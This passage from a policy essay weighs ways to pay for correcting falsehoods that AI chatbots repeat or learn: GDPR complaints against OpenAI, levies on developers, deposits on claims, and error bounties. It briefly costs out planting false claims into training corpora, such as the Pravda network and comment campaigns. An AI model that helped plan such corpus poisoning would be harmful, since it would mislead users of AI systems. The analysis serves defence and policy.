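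A year later, noyb (2025) filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. noyb wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output and adjust the model. Ireland's regulator has since taken over the case. After 20 months, noyb still lists it as pending, with no news since June 2025. ChatGPT had stopped producing the false claim by the time of the complaint, which noyb attributed to the chatbot's new access to web search.

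Fines haven't worked so far. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, mostly over matters other than accuracy, such as its legal basis for using personal data. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) explains that the court ruled on jurisdiction without examining the alleged violations. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the fine had been the only final decision by any European regulator on ChatGPT's launch period.

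Regulators have achieved more through pressure. Within weeks of a temporary Italian ban in 2023, OpenAI gave people a way to keep their data out of training. The Irish regulator DPC (2026) records a settlement in which an AI company promised to filter a person's verified data out of future training runs. But such a filter removes true statements along with false ones, and a model that has learned less about someone is less able to contradict a falsehood it finds in a search.

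When the system works, the victim pays only for finding the error, and the company and the regulator pay for the rest. But the GDPR covers only personal data about living people, so it doesn't help a company like Wolf River, and it doesn't apply to the coati's invented nickname or a false claim about a vaccine. A politician could also demand the "correction" of a true statement they dislike. The GDPR makes allowances for free expression, but a company facing thousands of demands may find it cheaper to block a name than to work out who is right.

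### Charging developers for the text

Under a levy, every developer above a certain size would pay a small percentage of its revenue into a fund for maintaining public text, and nobody would have to prove that a particular error caused harm. Many European countries already do something similar for music and film by adding a charge to the price of devices that can copy them and passing the money to rights holders.

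Each developer prefers to let the others pay for corrections, and a levy would solve that problem. A levy alone wouldn't make corrections cheaper, but it would make companies pay for work that volunteers now do for free. At 0.1% of revenue, OpenAI alone would owe $13 million a year, more than the Wikimedia Foundation now earns from all its commercial customers. If each check took five minutes and checkers earned $30 an hour, that would pay for checking 5.2 million of the 150 million flags that the CLAIRE system might raise in English Wikipedia.

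Paying people could also drive volunteers away. Some might resent working for free beside paid staff, and others might decide the work was no longer their responsibility. If the $13 million led English Wikipedia's editors to cut their $60 million worth of unpaid time by more than 22%, they would withdraw more work than the fund bought. Nobody knows whether the loss would be that large. Spending the money on things volunteers don't much enjoy or can't do would be safer, such as keeping lists of retracted papers, paying for access to sources and building tools like RetractionBot.

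Independence is a harder problem, since whoever distributes the money can favour some publishers over others. A government fund could withhold grants from a site that criticised the government. It could also support a bad site because the site had a good reputation. A fund that paid every Wikipedia edition by size would have helped pay for Croatian Wikipedia's falsehoods during the years when a far-right faction controlled it.

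Under a licence, a developer pays a site directly, without government involvement. The licence could require the site to spend the fee on corrections, but this is hard to enforce. If a site already spends $1 million a year on corrections, it can put a new $1 million fee towards them and move its own money elsewhere. It would be better for the licence to specify results, such as how quickly the site must handle reported errors. It is also hard to charge licence fees for text that anyone may copy, such as Wikipedia's.

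### Money behind a claim

Neither lawsuits nor levies make the person who planted the falsehood pay. Marshall Van Alstyne, an economist at Boston University, has proposed that speakers put up a deposit when they make a claim. Anyone could challenge the claim before a panel, and the speaker would lose the deposit if the panel found it false.

A deposit raises c, the price of an attempt in the cost ratio. In the earlier invented example, a bot posted a false claim for 10 cents, one post in 100 survived, and each correction cost $50, which gave a ratio of 5. Suppose each post also required a $1 deposit, and the bot's owner lost half of the deposits. An attempt would then cost an average of 60 cents and each surviving falsehood would cost $60, so the ratio would fall to 0.83. An honest speaker who lost one deposit in 100 would lose an average of one cent per post.

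Challenges are difficult to pay for. In the same example, verifying a claim cost $20 and settling the disagreement cost $10, so nobody would challenge a post to win $1. A deposit large enough to attract challengers would have to exceed $30, and few people would risk that to comment on a blog.

However, one verdict could cover many copies of a false claim, which would hurt people who publish the same lie repeatedly. Researchers counted 115 false claims across the Pravda network's 6.3 million articles. If one article in 100 contained one of them, each claim would appear in about 550 articles on average. At $1 per article, a single successful challenge would then cost the network about $550, which is more than enough to pay for the challenge.

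But the network publishes on its own sites, as Thomas Germain did with his hot-dog ranking, and nobody can demand a deposit there. A platform could require deposits from its own users or advertisers, and a search engine or AI developer could give more weight to claims backed by deposits. Weighting claims this way would favour the rich, because a government could afford to lose thousands of deposits if they made its propaganda more believable, while an honest person without savings couldn't back a true claim.

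Platforms could also charge a flat fee to post, which wouldn't require anyone to judge whether a comment is true. Someone planting a falsehood must post about 6,500 comments to get 250 into a corpus, so a fee of $1 per comment would raise the cost from $1,900 to $8,400. But an honest reader would also have to pay $10 to leave ten comments, and many would stop commenting.

Requiring people to register has a similar effect without a fee. Also demanding proof of identity would make planting falsehoods even harder, but it would silence whistleblowers and people who fear their government. Cutting off a content farm's advertising income spares ordinary speakers these burdens, though it works only on publishers who need the money.

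### Paying people to find errors

Many software companies pay strangers who report security faults, and a sponsor could pay people who report factual errors in the same way. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long offered $2.56 to the first person who finds each mistake in his books. At the University of Bern, a programme called ERROR pays reviewers to check published scientific papers, with a bonus for finding serious mistakes.

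The sponsor of a bounty pays only when somebody finds an error, and finders have a reason to use better tools, although the bounty itself doesn't reduce the work. An editor using CLAIRE would need about ten minutes to find and confirm a contradiction in Wikipedia, or $5 of work at $30 an hour. The sponsor would also have to check the reports, which can be expensive now that anyone can generate plausible ones with a language model. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its security bounties in January 2026 after receiving too many worthless AI-written reports. A small fee for each report, refunded if the report was right, would discourage people from sending reports they hadn't checked.

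A worse problem is that people could plant errors in order to report them. Adding a false sentence to Wikipedia takes perhaps a minute, or 50 cents' worth of time, and about half of the fibs that the philosopher Magnus planted there lasted two days. Each planted error that survived would take a fraudster about $1 worth of time, plus 50 cents' worth to report it from another account. Any bounty large enough to attract honest people would therefore attract fraudsters even more. A $5 bounty, for example, would just about repay an honest finder but give a fraudster a profit of $3.50.

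To keep people from planting errors and then claiming the bounty, a sponsor could pay only for errors that Wikipedia's page histories show were there before it announced the bounty. That would work for the existing backlog, which is large. Judging by CLAIRE's sample, English Wikipedia contains about 79 million facts that contradict something else in it. Bounties of $5 each would total around $400 million, so a sponsor would have to start with widely read pages or dangerous errors.

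For new errors, the sponsor could pay people a fixed fee to check pages it chose at random. A fraudster wouldn't know which page to tamper with and would earn nothing extra for finding an error. Most websites don't publish their old versions, so this may be the only safe kind of bounty for them.

### Who decides what is false?

A court, regulator, panel or bounty sponsor has to decide whether a claim is false, and attaching money to that decision gives them power over what people say. People who want to clean up the web usually give this objection too little weight. Arbiters make mistakes, and a panel that trusted peer-reviewed papers could once have taken a deposit from someone who correctly said that the invented disease bixonimania didn't exist.

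The threat of punishment also discourages people from saying things that are true but hard to prove. To avoid this, US courts have dismissed weak defamation suits early, giving speakers what one court called "breathing room". The judge in Starbuck's case discussed that policy in a footnote to her ruling, but found no Delaware law that required her to set a higher bar for his complaint.

The Munich judges accepted that Google can in principle claim the right to free expression, but gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced the text and no person was expressing a conviction. They also refused to forbid a negative conclusion that readers might draw for themselves. The distinction between a company's product and a person's opinion is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because readers also lose if a company reacts by hiding true criticism.

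Speech would be controlled even without a paid arbiter, because AI developers already decide in private which pages to discard and which answers to block, and most don't explain their choices. A public panel that published its reasons and heard appeals could be easier to challenge than a private filter. But a panel that could fine any speaker on any subject would be far more dangerous than one that could only order a company to correct a date of birth.

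The arbiter's pay also matters, because panel members who kept a share of forfeited deposits would earn more by ruling that claims were false. Paying them a fixed fee for each case would remove that incentive. Drawing the members by lot would make it harder for a government or a company to choose people who agreed with it.
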